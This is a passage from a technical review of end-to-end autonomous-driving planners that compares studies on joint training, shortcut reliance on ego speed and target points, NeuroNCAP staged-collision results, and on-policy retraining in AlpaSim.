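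These results come from one simulator and one planner, with perception models from 2023. The perception network was not trained on Town05, and the overlap between its predicted and true map regions averaged only 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. A better network would lose less before the adapters are added, leaving less for them to repair, and the balance between misreading and missing information could change.

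### When a narrower interface drives better

Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* that giving the planner as much information as possible is not always best. They froze a perception network that produces a bird's-eye grid of 100 by 100 cells, trained planners that take this grid as input, and tested them in closed loop on Bench2Drive's 220 short CARLA routes.

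A planner that could attend to all 10,000 cells scored 66.9. Hiding the cells at the far left and right raised the score to 72.4, and merging each remaining 4 by 4 patch into one cell, which left 375 cells, raised it to 82.6. Merging 5 by 5 patches instead lowered it to 66.4. In open-loop tests on recorded drives, the average path error was 1.45 metres with the full grid and 1.43 with 375 cells, so it barely changed even though the driving score rose by about 16 points.

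Holtz and colleagues think that the planner with the full grid had learned to recognise landmarks in the training towns and act on them. Its attention often landed on distant or hidden places that were irrelevant to the drive. Hiding the outer cells only at test time, from a planner trained with them, still raised the score to 71.8, which suggests that using those cells had hurt its driving. They warn that motorway driving needs long-range vision, so this much compression may not work there.

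These results are compatible with DriveAdapter's, because the two studies changed different things. Jia and colleagues added information that the planner lacked and trained the adapters to use it through feature matching, while Holtz and colleagues removed detail that a planner trained only by imitation had misused. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its planner first proposes paths from a compressed view of the scene, then looks up full-resolution camera features only in a corridor along each path. This improved the planning scores of three planners that represent the scene in different ways. The complete GGDriver model scored 72.2 in closed loop on Bench2Drive without perception labels.

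### What "separate" means in UniTeD

Newer papers often report that unified systems beat separate ones. *UniTeD* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the most direct comparisons. Its queries for other road users, map elements and the car's own plan go through a single decoder and attend to each other at every layer, so the plan can influence perception as well as the reverse. A diffusion process refines all of them together.

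On NAVSIM, a system with separate perception and planning scored 84.1 out of 100, and a unified one scored 88.5. With a diffusion planner in both, the scores were 86.7 and 89.5. Using diffusion for perception as well raised the unified system's score to 90.2. Most of the first gain, from 84.1 to 88.5, came from an increase in the share of plans that stay on the drivable road, from 91.9% to 96.7%.

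Zhao and colleagues credit joint learning, but their label "separate" covers UniAD, whose modules train together. They describe PARA-Drive as separate in their text and as unified in a table. "Separate" refers to how perception and planning exchange information, so their comparison is closer to a test of a two-way interface than of joint training.

NAVSIM isn't a closed-loop test either. Zhao and colleagues ran only the complete model in closed loop, where it scored 87.3 on Bench2Drive. HiP-AD, a unified model without diffusion, scored 86.8 with the same amount of training data. DiffRefiner, which they class as separate, scored 87.1 with more than twice as much. Differences this small are weak evidence on whether the unified design helps in closed-loop driving.

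UniTeD also had to fix an interface shift inside its own network, even though the network trains end to end. It refines its queries in steps, and each step takes the previous step's output as input. Training mainly corrects the few queries that best match the recorded answer, so in use the later steps receive many leftover queries unlike those they trained on. Resetting the low-confidence queries to their starting values between steps raised the NAVSIM score from 88.2 to 90.2, almost three times the gain from using diffusion for perception.

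### The same interface with and without joint training

A clean test of joint training would keep the planner's input type fixed, compare training with and without the planning error updating the upstream modules, and evaluate both versions in closed-loop driving. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close, but most of them evaluate only on NAVSIM, which is not fully closed-loop.

*DA-WAM* (2026) reports NAVSIM scores for four versions of a general-purpose video network that turns images into features, each frozen in one run and trained with the planner in another. Joint training scored higher with all four, by 1.9 to 6.4 points. But the frozen networks had no training for driving, so the gain may simply come from driving features suiting a driving task better than general ones.

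*ReDrive* (2026) splits such a gain into parts. A new planner trained on a frozen general-purpose encoder scored 86.7 on NAVSIM, while an encoder and planner trained together scored 90.4. Freezing that jointly trained encoder and training a new planner on its features gave 90.2. Nearly all of the gain was therefore in the features, and the planner didn't need to train alongside the encoder. Some of the gain may have come from a module that predicts future features, which also trained with the encoder, rather than from the planning error. These figures don't cover the reverse case, an old planner with a new encoder, which is the one that produces interface shift on the road.

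Passing the planning error further upstream doesn't always help. *ForeDrive* (2026) describes a planner that reads predicted future features. The planner scored 89.2 on NAVSIM when the planning error was used to train the network that makes those predictions, and 89.6 when it wasn't, though in the second case the error still trained the encoder by another path. Both scores are single figures from an open-loop test on recorded scenes, and the gap is small.

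*The Constant Eye* (2026) raises a more serious doubt about joint training. Training the image network with the planner gave a slightly higher score on the standard NAVSIM test, but the score dropped sharply when the researchers changed the appearance of the scenes. With the image network frozen, the score fell only from 86.4 to 84.5. The paper attributes the sharp drop to the image network having fitted textures and other quirks of the training recordings during joint training. The experiment changed how the scenes looked but not where the car was, so it doesn't measure state shift directly. It does show that joint training can lower performance on unfamiliar frames even when it improves performance on familiar ones.

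Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025) report the most dramatic closed-loop result in *DiffE2E*, whose planner reads fused camera and lidar features. When they trained perception first, froze it and then trained the planner, the car scored 82.9 on Longest6, a set of 36 long CARLA routes. When they trained everything together in one stage, it scored 18.2, kept its lane badly and completed only 22% of each route on average. The low score probably reflects a failed training run more than a limit of joint training, because the network had to learn perception and planning at the same time. A fairer test of joint training would train perception first and then let the planning error adjust it, as Hu and colleagues partly did with UniAD. *PerlAD* (2026) also freezes pretrained perception, then trains a planner meant for closed-loop driving, partly by reinforcement learning.

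Joint training can hurt when tasks compete for the same weights. Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, studied this in a small network for robots that move through crowds. They trained one copy for prediction and one for planning, allowed each to change only its own set of weights, and merged the most important changes into one network. The average planning error was 0.40, compared with 0.93 after ordinary joint training. When they forced the two sets to overlap by 30%, the error rose from 0.42 to 0.48.

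Seo and colleagues then applied the method to HiP-AD, keeping its architecture but separating the perception losses from the planning losses. In closed-loop tests on a small subset of Bench2Drive, route completion rose from 90.6% to 96.0%, but the driving score rose only from 85.9 to 86.6. Holtz and colleagues found that a single model's score can vary by about a point between runs, so the gain in driving score may be due to chance.

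The closest thing to a clean test concerns the handover from planning to control. *Beyond Planning* presents DIVA, in which a learned controller reads the planned path and the planner's internal features, and a differentiable model of the car lets control errors flow back into the planner. A gate scales that backward flow by a factor $\lambda$:

$$G_\lambda(x) = \mathrm{sg}(x) + \lambda\,\big(x - \mathrm{sg}(x)\big),$$

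where $\mathrm{sg}$ returns its input but blocks any gradient. The output always equals $x$, so the controller receives the same kind of data whatever $\lambda$ is. At $\lambda = 0$ the planner trains as if it were alone, and at $\lambda = 1$ it feels the full control error.

On 52 hard Bench2Drive routes, driven in closed loop, DIVA scored 65.5 without joint training ($\lambda = 0$), 69.3 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 60.7 with $\lambda = 1$. The difference between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ is not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 11.3 points worse to 3.7 points better for $\lambda = 0$. The drop at $\lambda = 1$ is significant. The full control error distorted the planner's route, increasing its average error from 0.165 to 0.207 metres.

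On all 220 routes, with the same standard controller, a planner trained alone scored 83.3 and one trained jointly scored 83.8. Replacing the standard controller with the learned one raised the score to 86.7. The learned controller had trained partly on the planner's own output and could see the scene features as well as the path, though it also had the advantage of learning through an accurate model of the car. Perception stayed frozen in all these runs, so they can't show what joint training does between perception and planning.

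The same experiments include a controller that, much like Roach, was better on clean input and worse on real input. It uses optimisation to plan its commands over the next two seconds. On routes almost free of traffic, where the planned path was clean, it had the highest driving score in most conditions. In traffic it scored 79.6, the lowest of the four systems tested, because it followed the whole planned path, including the noisy far end. The standard controller steers towards a point a short way ahead, so errors at the far end of the path hardly affect it.

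## Whether a jointly trained planner acts on what its own perception reports

Joint training and learned features give a planner access to what perception has detected, but they do not guarantee that the plan depends on it. UniAD's planner attended to a car that its tracker had missed, which is encouraging. But a network can also detect a car correctly and then plan a path straight into it. Recorded drives rarely reveal this failure, because the human driver avoided every obstacle, and a plan that merely continues the human's speed and heading usually avoids them too.

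### Staged collisions in NeuroNCAP

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) built a closed-loop test in which the car crashes unless it reacts. They trained a separate neural renderer on each of 14 sequences they chose from nuScenes. The renderer learns the three-dimensional scene from the recorded images and can then draw what the cameras would capture from a new position or with a recorded vehicle moved.

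The researchers removed the moving traffic from each scene and put one vehicle back as a threat. The threats imitate tests by Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme for new cars. The vehicle stands in the tested car's lane in a stationary scenario, has drifted into that lane from the opposite direction in a frontal scenario, and crosses the lane in a side scenario. If the tested car keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds. Each scenario runs 100 times, with small random changes to the threat's position, heading and speed.

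At each step the renderer draws the images, the network plans a path, a controller turns the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model moves the car. A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

$$4 \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{v_i}{v_r}\right),$$

where $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ the impact speed if the car had done nothing. A car that halves the impact speed gets 2.

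Ljungbergh and colleagues compared the public versions of UniAD and VAD with a braking rule they wrote that uses only the same networks' detections. The car brakes if the network detects an object within 2 metres to either side of its path and less than two seconds' travel ahead, and otherwise continues at constant speed. They also tested UniAD's hand-written correction of the planned path and built an equivalent for VAD.

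| Collision rate in NeuroNCAP (%) | Stationary | Frontal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, raw plan | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
| VAD, raw plan | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| Braking rule on UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Braking rule on VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |
| UniAD, corrected plan | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| VAD, corrected plan | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |

The raw plans nearly always hit a stationary vehicle, and poor perception doesn't explain these crashes. At a distance of 5 to 15 metres, UniAD detected the vehicle 97% of the time and VAD 100% of the time. The criterion was lenient, counting any detection that overlapped the vehicle at all or had its centre within 2 metres. But the braking rule, using only these detections, avoided the crash in more than nine runs out of ten.

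Rendering errors could have impaired planning without affecting detection scores. To check this, Ljungbergh and colleagues ran both networks in open loop on the original scenes, with both real and rendered images. UniAD's path error three seconds ahead rose from 1.16 metres on real images to 1.24 on rendered ones, and its detection score hardly changed. VAD's detection score fell by about 3 points out of 100. These differences are far too small to explain collision rates around 90%.

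The rule fails in the frontal scenarios because only steering can avoid the crash. Suppose the car and an oncoming vehicle both travel at 10 metres per second, and the rule starts braking when the gap is 20 metres. At a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 8.3 metres to stop, which would be enough if the other vehicle were stationary. But the oncoming vehicle reaches it after 1.2 seconds, at a relative speed of 12.6 metres per second instead of 20. That gives a score of about 1.5, compared with the rule's actual frontal scores of 1.80 and 1.85. In the side scenarios, the crossing vehicle probably enters the rule's narrow corridor too late for braking to help.

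The braking rule therefore drives poorly but is useful for diagnosis. In the stationary scenarios, it shows that the network had the necessary information but the plan didn't use it. The cause is less clear with moving threats. Within 15 metres of an oncoming vehicle, UniAD correctly forecast that vehicle's position three seconds later 77% of the time, and VAD did so 65% of the time. Some frontal crashes may have come from a bad forecast.

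### Correcting the plan after the network

In closed-loop driving, a hand-written correction that forces UniAD's plan to agree with the network's own predictions cut its stationary collision rate from 87.8% to 34.8%. Hu and colleagues had found that the correction reduced collisions in open loop, while Weng and colleagues had found that it increased them. The closed-loop result supports Hu and colleagues. Joint training had not achieved this agreement between plan and predictions.

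Still, the correction sometimes caused the crash. It moves each waypoint separately and takes too little account of the car's width, so some adjustments were too small and the car clipped the obstacle. In the worst cases it pushed waypoints out on the wrong side of the other vehicle, and the car steered into it and accelerated just before impact. The formula allows this because, if one waypoint is just short of an obstacle's centre and the next is just beyond it, the optimiser pushes the first back and the second forward, and the car must speed up to follow them.

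The correction also uses no information about the road. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured how often planned paths cross the road's edge on nuScenes. The correction lowered UniAD's collisions with other road users from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised its rate of crossing the road's edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

Later work has kept the idea and fixed some of these faults. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a refinement layer after the network. On 220 closed-loop routes, the layer raised VAD's driving score by 13.6 points and cut collisions from 117 to 97. It also helped UniAD with the same settings. The layer checks whether the car's whole outline fits along the path. Removing that check increased collisions from 10 to 17 on 36 routes, over almost the same distance. Removing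 the term that rewards progress cut collisions to 2, but the driving score fell from 63.6 to 53.1 because the car completed less of its routes.

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a learned planner that caused a collision in 35 of 150 simulated scenes. With the braking system added, 9 of those 35 scenes got full marks, 9 still ended in a collision that was the car's fault, 11 ended with another vehicle hitting the car from behind, and 6 ended in other failures. A rule that only brakes can replace one crash with another, much as the NeuroNCAP rule did in the side scenarios.

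### Speed as a substitute for cameras

AD-MLP had already shown that a planner can score well on nuScenes by extrapolating the car's own motion. Many camera-based planners also receive this motion as "ego status", meaning the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate. Li and colleagues calculated that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead.

One version of VAD has a planner that receives ego status, including the car's speed, directly. Replacing all its camera images with blank ones reduced its detection and mapping scores to zero, but its average path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. That was still lower than the 0.72 metres for a version with working cameras whose planner did not receive ego status directly.

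Changing the speed input had the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues left the images unchanged but set the speed to 100 metres per second, the plan was off by 306 metres at three seconds. A car at that speed travels about that far in three seconds, so the planner was extrapolating from the speed input.

The shortcut also undermines joint training, because the planning error reaches the upstream modules only through $\partial g / \partial z$, the planner's sensitivity to the interface value $z$. If the car's own motion alone predicts the recorded path well, training can settle on a planner that barely responds to $z$, and the planning error then gives perception almost no training signal. Li and colleagues found signs of this in a simple network they trained only on the recorded path. When its planner received ego status, the network learned very quickly, but its image features were most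 active close to the car and often behind it, whereas without ego status they were most active in the area ahead.

Recorded braking can mislead a planner in the same way. A human driver who is 15 metres from a stationary vehicle has nearly always started to slow down already, so a planner can match the recording by continuing to slow down. In closed loop, the planner has to start braking itself. If it fails to, the car reaches 15 metres at full speed, and a planner that relies on its current motion will carry on. In Spencer and colleagues' yellow-light example, the same reliance sustains a mistaken braking action.

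A planner's reliance on ego status can't be the whole explanation for the NeuroNCAP results. Li and colleagues report that the released UniAD uses ego status only in its perception stage. Its raw plan still hit the stationary vehicle in 87.8% of runs. Ljungbergh and colleagues blame the difference between the staged scenes and the training data. The nuScenes dataset contains no collisions and few near misses, so even a planner without a shortcut has had few examples of avoiding a collision to learn from. Some recent planners remove the shortcut anyway. For *PrismAD*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2026) withheld ego status in their tests and gave separate planners the information about other road users, the road and the navigation command.

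*ExceptionDrive* (2026) directly tests whether a plan responds to the images. The benchmark edits a hazard into a recorded scene, keeps the navigation command and history the same, and compares the plans before and after. Across seven planners, including VAD, the best responded safely to only 21% of the hazards, and for every planner, more than 78% of the hazards produced no response. Perception may have caused some of these failures, since a planner can't avoid a hazard that the network never detected. Sensitivity to the cameras is necessary but doesn't ensure a correct response, because the planner whose path changed most was not the safest.

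### The pull of the next target point

Inputs other than speed can also displace perception. In CARLA, a navigation system usually gives the network "target points", which mark the route with positions in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, noticed that networks trained on fixed recordings completed long routes surprisingly well, although theory predicts that their errors accumulate.

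Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of a network called TransFuser, one that received target points and one that received only commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed far from them. The other completed 56% and left its route 0.86 times per kilometre. When the researchers forced the car out of its lane, the version with target points planned a path straight to the nearest target point. The expert always drives through these points in the recordings, so the network had learned to aim for them, and reaching one brought the car back to the middle of the lane.

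The shortcut thus corrects state shift by accident, but only while the next target point is close. When that point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner and drives into the opposite lane. In one such case, the network planned this path even though its own map of the road was quite accurate.

Jaeger and colleagues traced part of the problem to the connection between perception and the planner. TransFuser averaged its whole grid of image features into one vector, which discarded where things were, so the planner had exact coordinates for the target point but only a coarse summary of the road. Replacing the average with attention, which lets the planner look up individual grid cells, raised route completion from 84% to 93% and cut collisions with static objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras, which broadened the range of states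 seen in training, cut these collisions further, to 0.10 per kilometre.

Jaeger and colleagues also changed the network's output from waypoints to a separate path and target speed. Waypoints set at fixed time intervals combine path and speed, and TransFuser averaged the possible speeds when the future was uncertain, such as when a light might turn red. Predicting path and speed separately made steering more accurate without lowering the driving score, but the two outputs now have to agree.

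### An expert with the same view as the student

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) examined why later versions of TransFuser still drove much worse than the expert they copied. The expert is a rule-based program that reads the simulator's true scene state. It brakes for pedestrians TransFuser's cameras cannot capture, and it passes close to other vehicles because it knows their exact speeds.

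Both habits weaken the link between perception and the plan. When the expert brakes for someone hidden behind a van, the student learns that braking need not have a visible cause. Its cameras show only the van, so it learns the average response to that view, which is to slow slightly beside every van.

Nguyen and colleagues restricted the expert to road users and traffic lights within the student's camera view. They made it drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, brake for nearby hazards even without a predicted collision, and leave more room when turning across oncoming traffic. They then trained the same network on the same amount of newly recorded driving. On the long CARLA routes of Longest6 v2, the driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. The restricted expert drove as well as the old one, so the whole gain came from demonstrations that the student could follow.

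| Successive changes by Nguyen and colleagues | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier network, original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Same network, restricted expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point supplied earlier in the network | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More varied recordings, plus radar | 62 | 95.2 |

The third row of the table concerns the target-point shortcut. In the earlier network, the target point entered only in a small final stage, which adjusted the path after the planner had finished attending to the scene. That stage influenced the steering but not the speed, which came from a separate output. Steering and speed always matched on the recorded route because the same expert driver produced both. Off the route, the final stage steered hard towards the target point, but the speed output had never been trained with steering like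 that. A car one lane away from its route could therefore be directed to turn sharply at a speed meant for gentle lane keeping.

This is an interface shift between two outputs of one end-to-end network that were trained together on every frame. Joint training kept them consistent only in the states it covered, and the mismatch appeared when the car left the route. Nguyen and colleagues infer this from the design and don't measure the mismatch separately. They attribute most of the gain from 34.1 to 40.7 to a different fix, since the old network often produced a meaningless path when the target point was far away or behind the car.

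Weakening the shortcut made most types of infraction rarer, but the car left its route more often. The shortcut had accidentally corrected for state shift by steering the car back to the next target point after it strayed, and the car had not learned another way to recover.

The final network nearly matched the expert it imitated on Bench2Drive, scoring 95.2 against 96.8. But it finished only 86.8% of the routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6% for the expert, and scored 62 against 73 on the longer Longest6 routes. Both benchmarks use towns that appear in the training data. On routes averaging 12 kilometres in a town that Nguyen and colleagues kept out of training, a similar network had a distance-adjusted score of 4.0, while the original expert scored 58.5. They attribute the remaining gap mostly to behaviour cloning and recommend closed-loop training.

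### Penalising plans that contradict perception

A more direct approach is to train the planner to agree with the network's own detections. VAD does this with several training penalties for plans that conflict with the lanes it perceives and the vehicles it forecasts. Its raw plan still hit the stationary vehicle in 96.2% of NeuroNCAP runs, and Ljungbergh and colleagues conclude that the agreement did not carry over to such scenes. One likely reason is that a collision penalty is zero when the plan stays clear of everything, and a plan that copies careful human drivers nearly always does so on ordinary recordings. The penalty therefore has almost nothing to correct during training.

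Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, went further and made perception the main teacher. Their network, which resembles VAD, first chooses among the current, left and right lanes as its own perception reports them. Where the expert's recorded path runs close to the perceived centre of the chosen lane, the training target becomes the lane centre. If the planned path overlaps another road user's forecast position, the network incurs the penalty

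$$\sum_{t \in T_{\text{coll}}} \max\big(0,\; \beta - \lVert p_t - q_t \rVert\big),$$

where $T_{\text{coll}}$ contains the moments of overlap, $p_t$ is the car's planned position, $q_t$ is the other road user's forecast position and $\beta$ is a chosen distance.

On Bench2Drive this network scored 78.1, against 42.4 for VAD. Huang and colleagues also removed the parts in turn and measured success in merging and overtaking. The network succeeded in 15% of these tests with imitation alone, 25% when it also followed lane centres, and 34% when it also chose among lanes. Adding the collision penalty raised this to 54%. Imitation and the penalty without the lane parts reached only 16%, perhaps because a car that must avoid obstacles also needs to know where else it can go. A network trained without imitating the expert's path succeeded in 33%, more than twice the rate of imitation alone, despite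 a path error of 2.89 metres.

These ablations are good evidence that a plan can be made to depend on perception, and that this matters more for driving than closeness to the expert's path. They don't show that the dependence holds in unfamiliar scenes, where VAD's penalties failed, because Bench2Drive's tests use the same simulator as its training clips and many of the same kinds of situation. The method also makes the planner more vulnerable to perception errors, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and its comfort score was 12.4, compared with 46.0 for VAD.

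*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) replaces imitation for part of the decision with a planner that rates candidate speeds by whether they would lead to a collision. The paper attached this planner to a camera-only relative of the LEAD network and tested it on NAVSIM's second stage, which uses rendered views near the recorded route. The share of plans without an at-fault collision rose from 79.9% to 90.3%. In CARLA, the method beat imitation when the expert's driving was noisy but only matched it when the expert followed clear rules. Like the LEAD result, this suggests that much of the trouble comes from what the demonstrations teach.

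### Training on staged threats

If planners fail because their training recordings contain few near misses, engineers can create artificial ones. Two studies from late 2026 did this while keeping perception frozen, and tested the result on NeuroNCAP.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) found that two newer networks, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, had detected the threat in 95.8% and 95.9% of their collisions. A threat counted as detected if the network located it in at least half of the observations between 5 and 35 metres. Raising the threshold to 70% lowered the shares only to 92.5% and 89.3%. Missed detections therefore explain few of the crashes, but the planner may not be responsible for all the others, because this method counts a wrong forecast as a planning failure.

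Seyam and colleagues then looked for situations that each planner handled badly. Searching with rendered images would have been far too slow, so they copied the network's planning head and fed it features computed from the true positions of lanes and vehicles. An optimiser adjusted an attacking vehicle's acceleration and steering to bring it as close as possible to the planner's car. A separate search looked for an escape path, and they discarded any attack that left none after a one-second reaction delay. For each network, they rendered only 50 of the resulting scenes and retrained the planning head on these and ordinary nuScenes driving.

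On NeuroNCAP, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%, the lowest rates among the results compared here. Their errors in ordinary driving hardly changed. Since perception didn't change, its features must already have contained enough information to avoid many of the crashes, and the planner had not learned to use it. Improving the planner in these networks did not require more joint training.

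The remedy is specific to each planner. Training DiffusionDrive on the scenes built to defeat SparseDrive lowered its collision rate only to 30.8%. Frontal threats remained the hardest type for both networks.

*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) staged threats without reference to a particular planner, by moving vehicles onto a collision course in reconstructed nuScenes scenes, and calculated an evasive path for each. After training on 100 of these scenarios, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, although its path error rose. UniAD's collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%, even though its three-second path error on unseen staged scenes dropped from 16.8 to 2.0 metres.

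Theocharous and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the two networks choose a path. SparseDrive selects from a stored set of candidates, and the researchers had added nine evasive ones to its original 18. UniAD has no such set. They didn't test this explanation separately, but they found that adding the candidates without retraining raised SparseDrive's collision rate to 57.0%.

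The unmodified SparseDrive collided in 28.0% of runs in one study and 52.7% in the other, so scores from different papers are not comparable, and the useful evidence is mainly the change within each study. The retrained network in *CriticalScenes* did about as well as the unmodified one in the study by Seyam and colleagues.

Larger models and more data have helped less. Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025), in *VaViM and VaVAM*, pretrained a video model on more than 1,700 hours of driving and added a planner trained by imitation. The planner had the best frontal results on NeuroNCAP at the time, but neither a larger model nor more data consistently made it safer in closed loop. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025), a planner built on a language model, collided in 59.4% of runs, and further reinforcement learning on nuScenes clips made its overall result worse. *ImagiDrive* (2025) predicts the coming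 scene and plans again, which lowered its collision rate by 7.3 points in one comparison and 3.7 in another.

NeuroNCAP stages its threats, which limits what it can show about closed-loop shift. The other vehicle follows a fixed path whatever the car does, and the crash comes about four seconds after the start, so the car's own errors have little time to build up. The planner mostly faces a scene unlike its training data, although a car that fails to brake soon reaches a state caused by its own error, such as being 10 metres from a stationary vehicle at full speed. Seyam and colleagues also trained planners on data showing the car recovering from displaced positions with no threatening vehicle, which is the usual remedy for state shift. This lowered SparseDrive's collision rate only from 28.0% to 23.8%, and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 34.7%.

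## How end-to-end networks drive in states they reached themselves

A NeuroNCAP run ends too soon for a car's own small errors to add up. Newer simulators let a network follow its own plans for 20 seconds or more through a reconstruction of a real street. Many networks that do well on recorded drives fail most of these scenes. Retraining the same networks on the states they reached repairs much of the failure, so state shift causes part of it. Unfamiliar cameras, the controller that follows the plan and the rules of the simulators cause some of the rest.

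### Simulators built from recorded drives

AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. 3D Gaussian splatting represents each street as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. AlpaSim can then draw the street from positions where no camera has been. Ten times a second, it draws what the car's cameras would capture, the network plans a path, a controller turns the path into steering and acceleration, and the car moves. The next images show the street from the car's new position. Other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does.

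A car fails a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or strays more than 4 metres to the side of the recorded path. A failed scene scores 0. In any other scene, a car that has covered a share $p$ of the recorded route scores

$$\min(1,\; 1.25\,p),$$

and AlpaSim averages these scores over all the scenes.

A car scores 0.75 for covering 60% of a route without failing, but zero if it leaves the road once, even if it covers the whole route. The 4-metre limit exists because the rendered images get worse farther from the recorded path. AlpaSim can therefore test a car that is two or three metres off that path, but not one that is much farther away.

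### Drive, label, retrain

On-policy training runs DAgger's loop in a simulator instead of on the road. The network drives, an expert of some kind labels the states it reached, and the network retrains on the labels and drives again. A planner trained on human drives approaches the average human action over recorded states, while a planner trained in this loop approaches

$$g^*(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\big[\,a^*(s) \;\big|\; f(O(s)) = z\,\big],$$

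where $a^*$ is now the labeller's action and the states come from the network's own driving. The interface value $z$ comes from the deployed perception in those states, so the training data contains both interface shift and state shift.

One round of the loop would keep the jointly trained lane-keeping car from the earlier example in its lane. Its perception never output an offset above 0.3 metres, so in a wind of 0.2 metres a step the car drifted from 0.3 metres out to the lane line at 0.8. Suppose the labeller sets each correction to half the true offset. On that drive, perception output 0.3 for every offset from 0.3 to 0.8 metres, so the average label for that output is 0.275 metres, more than the wind moves the car in a step. The retrained car settles into swinging between offsets of about 0.25 and 0.33 metres, although its perception hasn't changed.

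The next round can undo this because the new drives contain only small offsets. The label for a value of 0.3 is now about 0.16 metres, and a planner retrained on these drives alone would drift out again. DAgger reduces this problem by keeping the old drives in the training set. A lasting fix would require training perception to distinguish 0.3 metres from 0.6.

### Two networks before and after on-policy training

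A human can't label hundreds of thousands of simulated states, so *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) trains a teacher to do it. The teacher is a small privileged planner that learned by reinforcement learning in PufferDrive, a simulator that supplies the positions of lanes and vehicles as numbers and draws no images. Whenever the student network reached a state in AlpaSim, the researchers copied that state into PufferDrive and let the teacher drive on from there. The teacher's path became the student's target. On a machine with eight GPUs, collecting 32 drives took 524 seconds, labelling them took 13.5 and updating the student took 6. Nearly all the time went to drawing images and running the student.

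They applied the method to two camera-based networks. LTFv6 is a camera-only relative of the LEAD network, and its planner also receives the car's speed and acceleration. VaVAM, the planner built on a pretrained video model, uses one front camera and doesn't receive the speed. In both, they froze the image network and trained only the planning layers. For comparison, they also trained each network further with behaviour cloning, on human paths from the same 1,669 training scenes with images rendered by AlpaSim. In another comparison, they let the student drive, but whenever its plan strayed more than 3 metres from the human path, they led it back over two seconds and used the path back as the label.

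They tested each version on 441 other scenes. Path error is the average distance from the human path over three seconds, measured on recorded positions.

| Training by Da Col and colleagues | LTFv6 score (of 100) | LTFv6 path error (m) | VaVAM score (of 100) | VaVAM path error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 26.5 | 4.34 | 3.9 | 6.78 |
| More behaviour cloning | 12.8 | 0.60 | 25.2 | 4.43 |
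| Led back to the human path | 32.9 | 0.75 | 30.7 | 4.92 |
| On-policy, labels from the teacher | 41.8 | 1.67 | 37.1 | 6.20 |

Behaviour cloning brought LTFv6's plans seven times closer to the human path but halved its driving score. Unfamiliar images can't explain the drop, because the cloned version had trained on AlpaSim's images and the released version hadn't. The share of scenes with an at-fault collision rose from 10.2% to 26.0%, while the distance driven between infractions barely changed, from 0.23 km to 0.24 km.

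Da Col and colleagues don't isolate the reason. One possible cause is the speed shortcut that Li and colleagues found in VAD, since LTFv6's planner also receives the car's speed. Another is that copying human drives overwrote some of what LTFv6 had first learned in CARLA, partly from a privileged expert, much as imitation overwrote Roach's skills.

VaVAM, by contrast, gained more from behaviour cloning, which raised its score by 21.3 points, than from on-policy training, which added a further 11.9. Its planner had learned from city recordings in which fewer than 1% of scenes exceed 50 km/h, compared with 22% of AlpaSim's scenes, so it could gain a lot from any driving that resembled the test. For this network, the unfamiliar scenes probably mattered more than state shift.

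The two on-policy rows in the table differ in label quality. A label that leads back to the human path gets worse as the car strays, because the human drove that path from a different position and at a different time. This comparison used only part of RoaD, an existing method, because the full version needs a network that proposes several plans at once. It may therefore understate how well human recordings can work as labels.

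After on-policy training, LTFv6 caused a collision in 23.4% of scenes, more than twice the released version's share. But its distance between infractions rose from 0.23 to 0.43 km, mostly because it left the road about half as often. On the private scenes of a public AlpaSim competition, its score rose by 7 points (25.1 to 32.2) instead of 15, while VaVAM's rose from 6.7 to 35.8.

The handover from planning to control limited both networks. The teacher scored only 64.8 when it had to express its driving as a path for AlpaSim's controller to follow. It drove 0.78 km between infractions that way and 1.75 km when it steered and accelerated directly. The effect on VaVAM was larger. At highway speed, VaVAM often planned to slow down faster than the car could brake, and the controller, which limited braking but not sideways acceleration, steered the car off the road instead. Adding a limit on the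 combined acceleration raised the on-policy VaVAM's score from 37.1 to 50.6 without further training, a bigger gain than on-policy training had added over behaviour cloning.

### What on-policy training fixed in openpilot

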